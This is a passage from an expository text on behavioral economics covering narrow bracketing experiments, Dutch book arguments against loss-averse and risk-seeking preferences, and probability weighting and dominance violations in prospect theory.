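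Showing the totals made the dominated choice almost disappear in three of the four problems where Rabin and Weizsäcker tried it. In the fourth, a survey problem that relied on loss aversion, 29% still chose the dominated pair. That pair gave an even chance of losing $1,000 or breaking even, while another available pair gave an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $100. Narrow bracketing cannot explain this choice, and Rabin and Weizsäcker had no good explanation. They suggested that people may have preferred the option with fewer nonzero outcomes, or that the $1,000 loss looked worse next to a small gain. Some of the 50% who chose the dominated pair in the separate version probably did so for the same unknown reason, so that figure overstates the effect of narrow bracketing.

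In the problem with a sure $1,500, no combination of choices can end in an overall loss. Someone who added up the two decisions would therefore take the risky loss only if she were risk seeking for gains. Few people are, but 67% took the risky loss.

Dominated pairs are one sign that people failed to add up their choices, and a comparison of two versions of the survey gives another. Both versions offered the same 16 combinations of outcomes but grouped them into decisions differently. Respondents who added up all their choices should have answered both versions alike, whatever their attitude to risk. The answers differed so much that at most 33% of respondents could have added up all their choices.

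Rabin and Weizsäcker then estimated how common narrow bracketing is. Their statistical model includes people who consider each choice alone and people who consider the total. Both types share the same value function and sometimes make random errors. The best fit attributed 89% of the choices to narrow bracketing and 11% to broad bracketing, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A model with only narrow bracketers fitted nearly as well, while a model with only broad bracketers did little better than random choice.

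The 89% estimate is based only on hypothetical choices, and it is probably less certain than its standard error suggests, because people differ in how much risk they like and the model gives everyone the same value function. When Rabin and Weizsäcker allowed the two types to have different curves, the share of broad bracketers stayed at 11%. The estimated curve for the whole group was concave for gains and convex for losses, but the model did not allow any other shape. An earlier version of the paper with a more flexible curve produced a similar result. For this curve, K was about $183, so a single pair of choices could make a typical respondent lose nearly that much for nothing.

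Mathematical skill and education had little effect on how often people bracketed narrowly. Respondents who solved three mathematical problems correctly chose dominated pairs somewhat less often, and those with a bachelor's degree chose them slightly more often, but neither difference was significant. Difficulty with arithmetic is probably not what stops people from adding up their choices.

### Direct tests of narrow bracketing

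The 1981 problem can show that someone fails to add up her choices, but it cannot show that she considers each choice alone (narrow bracketing), because any pair of answers fits narrow bracketing with some risk attitude. The people who avoid the dominated pair are also hard to classify, and with real money they are usually the majority. *Revealing choice bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2024) notes that 72% of Rabin and Weizsäcker's paid participants avoided the dominated pair, as did 68% in a 2019 experiment by Koch and Nafziger.

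Ellis and Freeman designed an experiment in which either kind of bracketing could fail. Participants made five decisions, some with two parts, and were paid for one decision picked at random. In a two-part decision, the payoffs from both parts were added together. The participants knew this, because they had to calculate such a payment in a quiz before they started.

In the risk experiment, 99 students divided tokens between two assets. One asset paid if a die showed 1 to 3, and the other paid if it showed 4 to 6. One decision had these two parts:

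- 10 tokens, each worth $1 on a low roll or $1.20 on a high roll;
- 16 tokens, each worth $1 on either roll.

The most common answer was to put 4 tokens on the low roll and 6 on the high roll in the first part, and 8 on each in the second. Each split looks sensible on its own, but together they pay $12 on a low roll and $15.20 on a high one. High-roll tokens are worth more in the first part, so a person who adds up the two parts should put all 10 of those tokens on the high roll and use the second part to balance the payoffs. Putting 12 of the second part's 16 tokens on the low roll would then pay $12 on a low roll and $16 on a high one, which is the same as the common answer on a low roll and $0.80 more on a high one. Putting 14 on the low roll would guarantee $14.

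The researchers tested for narrow bracketing by repeating the same part in different decisions. A narrow bracketer should divide her tokens the same way each time, whatever the other part contains. Allowing for one misplaced token, 44 of the 99 students passed every comparison, while only 0.4% of randomly generated answers would. Only 8 students passed the corresponding test for broad bracketing, which required them to avoid giving up money on both rolls in two different decisions.

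Ellis and Freeman also ran an experiment on dividing money between two strangers and another on shopping for imaginary apples and oranges with a known cash value. Across the three experiments, 40–43% of participants were consistent with narrow bracketing and 0–16% with broad bracketing. When the researchers assigned each person to the best-fitting model, 74% were classified as narrow bracketers, 13% as broad bracketers and 6% as in between.

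The second set of figures is higher because it counts people by the model that comes closest to their answers, while the first counts only near-perfect fits. It also corrects for how many sets of answers each model allows. Of about 63 million possible sets of answers in the risk experiment, narrow bracketing permits 87 if one error is allowed, while partial bracketing permits about 200,000. Partial bracketing therefore gets much less credit for fitting someone's answers. The results matter for Proposition 3 because the people it describes seem to be rare. Most people either ignored the other part or took full account of it.

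The shopping experiment shows that narrow bracketing is costly even without risk. The cash value of every basket was known, so the best choice did not depend on taste. Narrow bracketers earned an average of $1.34 less than broad bracketers on the two-part decisions.

People may fail to combine the gambles because they don't look at both parts, but warning them to read all the decisions first, as Tversky and Kahneman did in 1981, does not help much. When Ellis and Freeman encouraged participants in online follow-up experiments to examine both parts before choosing, more of them did so, but the share of broad bracketers hardly changed. In one version of the risk experiment, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers had seen everything they needed to add up the parts and still did not. Showing people the totals works far better, at least in the problems that Rabin and Weizsäcker tested.

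Some methods find a smaller share of narrow bracketers. Baillon and colleagues (2022) studied people who dislike gambles with unknown probabilities, and estimated that about half of them bracketed narrowly. Ellis and Freeman point out that this method can't show what the other half did. The share of narrow bracketers probably varies with the task, but no study described here found that most people add up their choices without help.

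### Sums, percentages and risk neutrality

Harvey had proved the expected-utility version of Rabin and Weizsäcker's first result in 1986, as part of his Theorem 4. He called preferences sum-dominance consistent if they never lead to the pattern in the 1981 problem, where a person chooses a sure sum over one gamble and a second gamble over another sure sum, although the opposite choices together would pay more at every probability. An expected-utility maximizer who prefers more money to less meets this condition if and only if she has constant absolute risk aversion.

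Harvey then pointed out that investors often think in percentages. Suppose that someone has a fund to invest and faces these two decisions:

- a sure gain of 6%, or a one-fourth chance of gaining 25% and otherwise nothing;
- a sure loss of 15%, or a three-fourths chance of losing 20% and otherwise nothing.

A person who is mildly risk averse for gains and risk seeking for losses takes the sure gain and the risky loss. Percentage changes multiply, so a gain of 6% followed by a loss of 20% leaves 1.06 × 0.80 = 84.8% of the fund. Together, her choices give her a one-fourth chance of gaining 6% and a three-fourths chance of losing 15.2%. The opposite choices would give her a one-fourth chance of gaining 6.25% (1.25 × 0.85 = 1.0625) and a three-fourths chance of losing 15%. Harvey had not tested this problem on anyone, but expected people to answer as they had in 1981.

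By the second part of Theorem 4, a person can avoid this mistake only if she has constant proportional risk aversion, which means that her attitude to a percentage gamble does not depend on the size of her fund, y. Her utility is then a logarithm or a power function of y. This follows from the result about sums, because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. She avoids the mistake exactly when her utility, as a function of log y, has constant absolute risk aversion, which makes it linear or exponential in log y. A linear function of log y gives logarithmic utility, and an exponential function of log y is a power of y.

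The third part combines the two conditions. If the utility curve is smooth, the first condition makes the Arrow–Pratt index a constant a, and the second makes the index times the fund y constant. Both can be true only if a = 0, which makes the curve a straight line. Harvey's own proof does not require smoothness. Anyone who judges each gamble alone and wants to avoid dominated combinations of both sums and percentages must therefore be risk neutral.

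Harvey concluded that these two principles, although each appears reasonable, are too restrictive to be standards of rationality because they would forbid all risk aversion. But the theorem assumes a ranking of gambles that does not depend on what else the person has chosen. Someone with logarithmic utility of wealth who considers both decisions together never picks a dominated total. At some levels of wealth, she prefers the risky gain when it is offered alone but the sure $240 when she has also agreed to lose $750, because the loss makes her poorer and therefore more cautious. The theorem therefore rules out combining ordinary risk aversion with narrow bracketing, but not risk aversion itself. It remains disputed whether choices that are acceptable one at a time must also be acceptable together.

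Harvey's model for people who care about ending with a gain or a loss, apart from the money, can also justify the students' answers in 1981. If only money mattered, a person with constant absolute risk aversion who values the risky gain at $245 would take the risky gain and the sure loss, which is the better pair. But she might also feel proud of any gain and embarrassed by any loss, whatever its size. Harvey calculated that she would then switch to the students' choices if the pride was worth at least $7 to her and avoiding the embarrassment was worth at least $21. The sure gain raises her chance of feeling proud from 25% to 100%, and the risky loss gives her a 25% chance of avoiding embarrassment. On average, this is worth 0.75 × $7 + 0.25 × $21 = $10.50, slightly more than the $10 she gives up by switching.

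This defense requires her to feel a gain and a loss separately even though both gambles pay out at the same time. Rabin and Weizsäcker considered a related defense, based on later work by Kőszegi and Rabin, in which people care about news of their future consumption. Treating risks separately can make sense if their results arrive at different times, because each result is separate news. In these experiments the results arrived together, so Rabin and Weizsäcker classified the choices as errors. The unanimous preference for the better total in 1981 does not settle the matter, because a single combined gamble offers no separate gain to be proud of. An analyst could learn more by letting a client make her two choices, showing her the totals, and asking whether she wants to change either choice.

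## Opposite bets, Dutch books, and whether values must add

Constant absolute risk aversion protects a person who judges independent gambles one at a time, but not one who judges gambles that depend on the same event this way. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if a coin lands heads and another pays $100 if it lands tails. Someone with an exponential utility curve and a = 1/100 values each ticket at about $38, so she refuses both at $40 each, although together they cost $80 and always pay $100. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti built a principle of rationality on cases like this in the 1930s.

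### De Finetti's book-making principle

De Finetti's idea was that decisions that are good separately should still be good together. He imagined an opponent who could take a person up on any of her preferences, so the result could depend on what the opponent knew and on the person's tactics. Diecidue and Wakker (2002), in *Dutch books*, removed the opponent and stated the principle for one person's preferences at one time. They start with a finite list of possible states of the world, exactly one of which is true. A gamble assigns an amount of money to each state. The principle forbids a book, which is a list of preferences, each for some gamble f over some gamble g, in which the f's together pay less than the g's together in every state.

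For example, a roulette player who would rather bet $1 on any single number than not bet has preferences that form a book. The wheel has 37 numbers and a winning $1 bet returns $36 in total, so betting $1 on every number always loses $1.

Diecidue and Wakker proved that if a person can rank all gambles and has a fair price (certainty equivalent) for each, her preferences allow no Dutch book if and only if she assigns a probability to each state and maximizes expected money. The main step of the proof shows that the fair price of a sum of gambles must equal the sum of their fair prices.

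1. Suppose P(f) + P(g) is more than P(f + g).
2. She is willing to take f in place of P(f), g in place of P(g), and the sure sum P(f + g) in place of the combined gamble f + g.
3. After all three swaps the gambles cancel, and she is poorer by P(f) + P(g) − P(f + g) in every state.
4. If P(f) + P(g) is less than P(f + g), the reverse swaps cost her the difference.

Suppose there is one ticket for each state, paying $1 if that state occurs. The full set pays $1 for certain, so if prices are additive, the ticket prices add up to $1. Each ticket's price in dollars is then the probability of its state.

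This conclusion rules out all risk aversion. In Diecidue and Wakker's example, a person prefers a sure $9 to a bet paying $20 on heads, and also prefers a sure $9 to a bet paying $20 on tails. These preferences form a Dutch book, because she would give up both bets, which together pay $20 however the coin lands, for $18. Her prices also no longer reveal her beliefs. If we read them as probabilities, she gives heads and tails less than 45% each, even though she may know that the coin is fair.

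The argument therefore needs a premise about value, which *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018) makes explicit. The premise is that the person is risk neutral and her utility is linear in some quantity that the bets can pay out. Diecidue and Wakker thought money could serve as that quantity for moderate stakes, and cited Rabin's calibration theorem in support. The theorem shows that a concave utility of wealth must be nearly linear over small sums to be sensible over large ones, but a kink at the reference point stays just as sharp however small the stakes are.

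### Two books against a gain-loss curve

The kink is enough to produce a book by itself. Take again the person who weighs each dollar lost as heavily as two dollars won. At a price of p, a ticket worth $100 on heads gives her an even chance of gaining 100 − p or losing p. Its value is

½(100 − p) − ½ × 2p = 50 − 1.5p,

so she pays at most $33.33. The same holds for the tails ticket. At $40 each ticket has a value of −10 to her, and she refuses both. She forgoes a sure gain of $20.

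Her curve is straight on each side of zero, so diminishing sensitivity plays no part. The only cause is that she counts the price of a losing ticket as a loss, separately for each ticket. The problem remains at smaller stakes, because she would pay only 33 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it wins.

The bend on the loss side causes a different mistake. Suppose a person values a loss at minus its square root and has to choose twice between losing $50 for sure and taking an even chance of losing $110 or nothing. The sure loss is worth −√50 ≈ −7.07 and the gamble −½√110 ≈ −5.24, so she gambles both times. If one gamble loses on heads and the other on tails of the same toss, she is certain to lose $110, whereas two sure losses would have cost her $100.

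Loss aversion plays no part here, since no outcome is a gain. But the square root is an extreme curve. With it, she would accept an even chance of losing up to $200 to avoid a sure loss of $50. With Tversky and Kahneman's median exponent of 0.88 and no probability weighting, the limit is just under $110, so a pair of opposite bets could cost her at most about $10 extra.

Both people violate the book-making principle, but neither has accepted bets that leave her worse off than not betting at all. A person with only a kink never will, because every bet she accepts has an expected value of at least zero, and such bets cannot add up to a certain loss. A person with the full prospect theory curve can accept bets that do. Suppose a wheel has 984 equal slots and, for each slot, she is offered a bet that loses $1,000 if that slot comes up and otherwise wins $1. With an exponent of 0.88 and a loss-aversion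 coefficient of 2.25, she values the loss at −2.25 × 1,000^0.88 = −982. The 983 winning slots, each worth 1, slightly outweigh it, so she accepts each bet. Whichever slot comes up, the 984 bets together win $983 and lose $1,000, for a net loss of $17. This is a Dutch book in the strict sense. It takes nearly a thousand bets because the curve's bend reduces the weight of large losses relative to small ones, while loss aversion increases the weight of all losses.

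### Must the values of bets add?

The classic argument derives the price of a set of bets from the prices of the single bets. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls this step the Package Principle, which says that if a person ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another, she ought to pay X + Y for both. The philosopher Frederic Schick challenged it in "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986).

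Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, restated the objection with two equations. Let p and q be events that cannot both happen, and let V be the value of a ticket or a set of tickets that pay the same prize:

V(ticket on p) + V(ticket on q) = V(both tickets) = V(one ticket on "p or q").

Consistency requires the second equation because its two sides describe the same payoffs. Frank Ramsey, who introduced this kind of argument in 1926, thought it absurd for someone's choice to "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". The first equation isn't required in this way, because things are often worth more or less together than apart. A person can reject it and still give one value to each package of payoffs. If someone offers her a package that is certain to lose, she sees what it pays and declines.

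Armendt's example is a traveler with $2 who needs $1 for the bus and would rather take a $6 cab. She will risk $1 to win $6 if a die shows a six, and would accept the same bet on a five. She won't take both, which is reasonable because she would have to walk home if both lost.

Armendt answered that dollars are the wrong measure in such cases, since losing the second dollar also means she has to walk instead of taking the bus. The payoffs should be in units of value that include the walk. He then asked why she might still value two bets together at less than the sum of their separate values. The natural reason is that combined losses weigh more heavily with her. But then she should also demand better odds when the stake on a single event doubles, and anyone who measures belief by betting odds already assumes that the odds don't depend on the stake. Armendt concluded that this critic is rejecting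 the whole approach to belief rather than finding a fallacy in the argument.

This reply doesn't work against a kink. The loss-averse person pays a third of the prize at any stake, so her odds are stable, yet her prices for heads and tails add up to $67 when the two tickets together are worth $100. Armendt admitted that his assumption about stakes doesn't exclude cases where the separate values add up to too little. Loss aversion is a common example. Armendt thought plausible examples were hard to find, though he mentioned a person who pays more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones.

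Measuring the payoffs in units of value doesn't settle the matter either. If the coin lands heads, she gains $60 on the heads ticket, worth 60 units, and loses $40 on the tails ticket, worth −80, for a total of −20. The total is the same on tails. By this measure, refusing both tickets saves her a certain loss of 20 units, but it also costs her $20 that she could have spent. The values can be added this way only if she experiences each ticket as a separate gain or loss.

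Armendt also considered whether formal utility theory could prove that values add. Ramsey, Savage and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey each showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility, which is additive. A critic can reply that the axioms were chosen to give this result. Jeffrey said of one of his own, "The axiom is there because we need it". Armendt therefore held that a Dutch book illustrates a flaw in a person's evaluations, but didn't claim that it could prove additivity to someone who doubted it.

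Harvey went further and argued that the principle of dominance should not apply to combinations of gambles. In his view, someone satisfies dominance if she never picks a dominated gamble from the options in front of her, and any rule about sums needs a separate justification. He reasoned that such rules, applied to both sums and percentages, forbid every attitude to risk except neutrality. Diecidue and Wakker's theorem strengthens his case, because for gambles on the same event the rule about sums is enough to require risk neutrality.

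Diecidue and Wakker themselves thought the principle too strict for gambles that offset each other. The heads ticket pays when the tails ticket doesn't, so holding both removes the risk that made each unattractive. They proposed forbidding a Dutch book only when its gambles are comonotonic, meaning that no two of them rank any two states in opposite orders. This weaker principle lets a person turn down both tickets and weight events in ways that ordinary probabilities don't allow.

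The loss-averse person still violates the weaker principle. The pair of choices that cost her $15 in the previous section is a Dutch book even if both gambles win on heads, so that neither can offset the other. Hedging can justify her refusal of the two tickets but not those choices. The weaker principle allows departures from risk neutrality only through the weights on events, so value must still be linear in money.

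### Seeing the bets together

The case against accepting a book assumes only that more money is better, not that values add. A person who refuses both $40 tickets has $20 less than she could have had, whether the coin lands heads or tails, and no attitude to risk makes that an advantage. This criticism applies to her refusal of both offers, and her separate prices of $33 may still be sensible.

If both offers are open at once, she has four options, and she can value the total of each. The table shows these values for both people described above, using their own curves.

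| Choice | Total on heads | Total on tails | Value of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss-averse person** | | | |
| no ticket | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| heads ticket only | $60 | −$40 | −10 |
| tails ticket only | −$40 | $60 | −10 |
| both tickets | $20 | $20 | 20 |
| **Risk seeker for losses** | | | |
| two sure losses | −$100 | −$100 | −10 |
| gamble on heads, one sure loss | −$160 | −$50 | −9.86 |
| two opposite gambles | −$110 | −$110 | −10.49 |

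The loss-averse person buys both tickets. Having paid $33.33 for the heads ticket, she would pay up to $66.67 for the tails ticket, because it now removes her risk. She can take the sure gain because her values don't add. The risk seeker also avoids the certain loss of $110, but she doesn't become cautious. She gambles once and takes one sure loss. This combination costs her $105 on average, and neither of the other choices dominates it.

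*Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* makes a similar point in reverse: it is unclear why someone who cares about the net result of all her transactions should accept every bet that looks fair alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* also notes that a person can always avoid a sure loss by refusing to bet. This does not help the loss-averse person, whose mistake was refusing bets.

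The timing of the offers also matters. If she doesn't know that a tails ticket is coming, she has no reason to buy the heads ticket at $40. If the tails ticket is offered after the heads ticket has gone, she can reasonably refuse that too. She then misses a sure gain that she never had the chance to choose.

If she knows both offers are coming, she can plan for them. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, used a pair of opposite bets to argue against having only a range of probabilities for an event. Each bet wins $15 or loses $10, and accepting both gains $5 for certain, but a person with a wide range might reject each one. Elga later corrected the argument. A person who judges options by their lowest expected utility over the range, and who foresees both bets, will see that once she has accepted one she will want the other, so she accepts both. Bradley and Steele (2014),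 in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argued that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The loss-averse person can reason the same way if she values the total outcome of the two bets. Either bet alone is worth ½ × 15 − ½ × 20 = −2.5 to her, and both together are worth 5.

People often fail to reason this way when they price each bet separately. Frederick, Levis and colleagues (2018), in *Valuing bets and hedges*, asked people how much they would pay for a voucher worth $10 if a coin landed heads, and how much for the matching tails voucher if they already owned the first. Together the vouchers are worth $10, so the two prices should add up to $10, and people who offer less for the first should offer more for the second. Across seven experiments with varying designs, only 9% to 32% of participants gave prices that added up to the prize.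 People who offered less for the first voucher tended to offer less for the second as well.

A person who would pay at most $3 for each voucher would refuse to pay $7.50 for the pair, which guarantees $10, and so would turn down a sure gain of $2.50. Frederick and colleagues thought it obvious that she would accept the $2.50 if someone handed it to her. She refuses because of how she prices the vouchers, and an explanation does little to change that. The researchers told 505 people that Bob had bought a heads voucher for $3, the most he would pay, and asked what he should pay for the tails voucher. The two answers offered were $7, because the pair guarantees $10, and $3, because each voucher has the same chance of winning. Only 53 chose $7.

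Choosing between packages was easier than pricing their parts. When the researchers spelled out what each package would pay, 74% of 299 people preferred the two vouchers to a heads voucher and a $5 bill, as a risk-averse person should. People who priced vouchers separately still took some account of what they already owned. In another experiment, participants offered an average of $6 for a 20% chance of $100 on its own, and $38 for the same chance when they already held the other 80%. But they had offered only $34 for the 80% chance, so they offered a total of $72 for the two pieces of a certain $100.

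## Weighted probabilities and dominated choices

The contradictions described so far come from the value function and from judging choices one at a time. Prospect theory also departs from expected utility by replacing each stated probability p with a weight w(p). This weighting can make a dominated gamble look better even when a person faces only one choice.

### Why prospect theory weights probabilities

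In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky found that most people preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. When they divided both probabilities by four, most people preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. No utility curve can explain both choices. With u(0) = 0, the first requires u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). The second requires 0.25 × u(3,000) < 0.2 × u(4,000), and multiplying both sides by four gives u(3,000) < 0.8 × u(4,000), which contradicts the first.

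Similar reversals occur when people are not told the probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman offered 156 money managers a choice between a sure $25,000 and a bet on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. The bet paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was above 35. Of the managers, 68% took the sure sum. A second problem changed only the payoff below 30 points, which became zero for both options, and 77% took the bet. Within each problem the two options pay the same below 30 points, so under expected utility that payoff cannot affect the choice. Yet 53% of the managers took the sure sum in the first problem and the bet in the second.

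Tversky and Kahneman used a weighting function with a single parameter:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Their students' median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, which gives these weights:

| Stated probability | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for a gain | 0.055 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Weight for a loss | 0.040 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

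Small chances get too much weight and large ones too little. With a value-function exponent of 0.88, 3,000 is worth 78% as much as 4,000. An 80% chance has a weight of 0.61, so a person prefers a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. The weights of 20% and 25% are 0.26 and 0.29, a ratio of 0.90, so she prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. When she faces the two choices in sequence, the same reversal can make her abandon a plan.

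The weights also explain why one person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. The median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78. A 5% chance of losing $100 was as bad as a sure loss of $8, and a 95% chance as bad as a sure loss of $84. So students took risks on unlikely gains and likely losses, and avoided risks on likely gains and unlikely losses. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

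Tversky and Kahneman considered the formula a good approximation only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. They warned that people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it altogether.

### How the 1979 version lets a worse gamble win

The 1979 theory applies the weight to the probability of each outcome separately. Compare a 10% chance of $100 with a gamble that offers a 5% chance of $100 and another 5% chance of $99. The second gamble is dominated, because it is the first with part of the prize cut by a dollar. But with the 1992 weights for gains,

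- the 10% chance of $100 is worth 0.186 × 57.5 = 10.7, which makes it as good as a sure $14.82;
- the two 5% chances are worth 0.132 × 57.5 + 0.132 × 57.0 = 15.1, which makes them as good as a sure $21.83.

The worse gamble is valued more highly because two small chances get more total weight when counted separately (0.26) than when combined (0.19). It would still be valued more highly if the second prize were $37 instead of $99.

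Kahneman and Tversky saw the problem and added an editing stage, in which people notice dominated options and discard them before valuing the rest. A person who compares the two gambles directly therefore picks the better one. Now suppose she can also choose a sure $18, which neither dominates the gambles nor is dominated by them. She prefers the two 5% chances to $18 and $18 to the 10% chance, but in a direct comparison she prefers the 10% chance to the two 5% chances. The editing stage thus prevents the dominated choice in a direct comparison but makes her preferences cyclic. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that their theory allowed such indirect violations of dominance.

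The distortion grows with more outcomes. Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, considered a gamble with a 1% chance of nothing and a 1% chance of each of 99 slightly different prizes just over $1. Separate weighting values this gamble the same as a sure $6.90, more than six times the best prize. Editing would stop someone from preferring it to a sure $2, which dominates it, but not from preferring it to an even chance of $10 or nothing, which the same formula values at $3.74, because neither of those gambles dominates the other.

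### The cumulative version

In 1982 the economist John Quiggin proposed weighting the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome, instead of the probability of the outcome itself. Tversky and Kahneman adopted this idea in 1992 in cumulative prospect theory, which values a gamble in four steps.

1. Separate the gains from the losses, and rank each group from the most extreme outcome to the one nearest zero.
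2. For each gain, find the probability of winning at least that much and the probability of winning more. Weight both probabilities with the function for gains.
3. Subtract the second weight from the first. The difference is the decision weight of that gain. Do the same for losses, using the probabilities of losing at least that much and of losing more.
4. Multiply the value of each outcome by its decision weight and add everything up.

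Tversky and Kahneman illustrated the method with a die. A person wins the number of dollars shown if it is even and pays that number if it is odd. The table shows the calculation for this example, using their median estimates.

| Outcome | Decision weight | Value of outcome | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| +$6 | w(1/6) = 0.239 | 4.84 | 1.16 |
| +$4 | w(2/6) − w(1/6) = 0.097 | 3.39 | 0.33 |
| +$2 | w(3/6) − w(2/6) = 0.085 | 1.84 | 0.16 |
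| −$5 | w(1/6) = 0.231 | −9.27 | −2.14 |
| −$3 | w(2/6) − w(1/6) = 0.119 | −5.92 | −0.70 |
| −$1 | w(3/6) − w(2/6) = 0.105 | −2.25 | −0.24 |

The total is −1.44, so she would pay about 60 cents to avoid a game in which she wins 50 cents on average. Every outcome has the same probability, but the largest gain and the largest loss get about two to three times as much weight as the others. The six weights add up to about 0.87. They need not add up to 1 when a gamble has both gains and losses, because gains and losses have separate weighting functions.

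Of the two 5% chances, the chance of $100 keeps its weight of 0.132, but the chance of $99 gets only w(0.10) − w(0.05) = 0.055. Together they weigh 0.186, exactly as much as a single 10% chance. The split gamble is now worth a sure $14.77, five cents less than the better gamble.

The same thing happens with any pair of gambles. For prizes x₁ < x₂ < x₃ and so on, the value of the gamble can also be written as a sum of steps:

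w(chance of at least x₁) × v(x₁) + w(chance of at least x₂) × [v(x₂) − v(x₁)] + …

A dominating gamble gives at least as high a chance of reaching each amount as the gamble it dominates, so none of its terms is smaller and at least one is larger. A similar argument works for losses.

Cumulative prospect theory limits which choices can count as contradictory. Wakker and Tversky (1993), in *An Axiomatization of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, showed that under the theory, an observer can infer from choices that one increase in money is worth more than another only if the gambles rank the states of the world in the same order and the outcomes compared are all gains or all losses. Outside those conditions, the theory permits choices that would contradict expected utility, because the weights may have changed.

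### People who choose dominated gambles anyway

The cumulative version of prospect theory cannot explain why someone would pick a dominated gamble. Tversky and Kahneman conceded this, having found such choices themselves in problems that hid the dominance.

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum devised a method for producing dominated choices. It starts with a gamble that offers a 90% chance of $96 and a 10% chance of $12. Splitting the 10% chance in half and raising the prize on one half to $14 makes the gamble better. Splitting 5% off the original gamble's 90% chance of $96 and lowering the prize on that part to $90 makes it worse.

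| | Outcomes | Cumulative value, as a sure sum | Separate weights, as a sure sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better gamble | 90% $96, 5% $14, 5% $12 | $70.27 | $69.97 |
| Worse gamble | 85% $96, 5% $90, 10% $12 | $69.73 | $75.34 |

About 70% of the undergraduates chose the worse gamble when Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete ran the experiment in 1998. Few people did so when Birnbaum split both gambles so that each branch of one matched a branch of the other. The mistake costs only 40 cents on average, but the cumulative theory rules it out whatever curve or weights a person has. Separate weighting predicts it because each added branch brings extra weight, and the better gamble has two poor branches while the worse one has two good ones.

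Birnbaum's own theories build on this splitting effect. They describe the choices better than cumulative prospect theory does, but they also allow violations of dominance, so they cannot serve as a standard for advice.

### Can gains and losses be valued separately?

Cumulative prospect theory adds the value of the gains in a gamble to the value of the losses, without letting either affect the other. It therefore makes a prediction that requires no estimates of curves or weights. Suppose that a person makes these two choices:

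- she prefers a 75% chance of winning $3,000 to an even chance of winning $4,200;
- she prefers a 25% chance of losing $4,500 to an even chance of losing $3,000.

She must then also prefer a gamble with a 75% chance of winning $3,000 and a 25% chance of losing $4,500 to an even chance of winning $4,200 or losing $3,000, because the first gamble has both the better gains and the better losses.

In *An Empirical Test of Gain-Loss Separability in Prospect Theory* (2008), George Wu and Alex Markle found systematic reversals, in which people preferred the gain part and the loss part of one gamble but chose the other gamble when the parts were combined. Wu and Markle suggested that people pay less attention to differences in probability when a gamble contains both gains and losses. An analyst could allow for this by using different probability weights for mixed gambles, but the value of the gains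 would then depend on whether losses are present, which the theory denies.

This result matters for measuring loss aversion. The usual method estimates the utility curve and probability weights from gambles with only gains or only losses, then attributes whatever they don't explain in mixed gambles to the loss-aversion coefficient λ. If people weight probabilities differently in mixed gambles, λ will include some of that difference as well as loss aversion.

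### Does the weight depend on rank?

Cumulative prospect theory restores dominance by making an outcome's weight depend on its rank. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) tested this assumption directly in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*.

Their method starts with a gamble that has a 40% chance of X, a 30% chance of $24 and a 30% chance of $18. They raise the $24 by $5 and find how much the $18 can fall before the person no longer prefers the change. This amount, k, measures the weight of the $24 relative to the $18. They then vary X. As long as X stays above $24, k should not change. When X falls below $24, the $24 becomes the best outcome, so its weight should jump from w(0.7) − w(0.4) = 0.16 to w(0.3) = 0.32, and k should rise.

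The average k was almost the same with X above $24 ($4.34) as with X just below it ($4.32). Across three sets of probabilities, the weights changed by at most 3% in either direction, while standard estimates predicted changes of 22% to 46%. Yet when Bernheim and Sprenger kept the ranks fixed and varied the probabilities, the same people's answers implied a clearly curved weighting function. The cumulative theory cannot explain both findings, because if the weights depend on rank, the first implies a straight function and the second a curved one.

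Returning to separate weights would not fit the evidence either. In another experiment, Bernheim and Sprenger split a probability p of receiving X into two probabilities of p/2, one of receiving slightly more than X and one of receiving slightly less. Separate weighting predicts that people will value the split gamble distinctly more, and the cumulative theory predicts almost no change, but people valued it distinctly less. Bernheim and Sprenger suggested that people weight each probability separately but also dislike gambles with many outcomes.

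Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, replied that the experiment had captured rules of thumb rather than preferences. Wakker added several objections in 2023.

- A change of $5 in one outcome of a complicated gamble was too small for subjects to think about carefully.
- The outcome X was the same in both gambles, so subjects could ignore it. An earlier experiment with the same flaw had also found no effect of rank, while one that avoided it did find an effect.
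- Diecidue, Wakker and Zeelenberg had used a similar method in 2007 with differences of at least €20, and their results mostly supported rank dependence.
- Bernheim and Sprenger used the wrong formula for the 1979 theory, which treats gambles that are certain to pay something in a special way.
- Dislike of many outcomes is not the usual finding. Wakker counted nine papers in which splitting mostly made gambles more attractive, three in which it mostly made them less attractive, and five with no clear direction.

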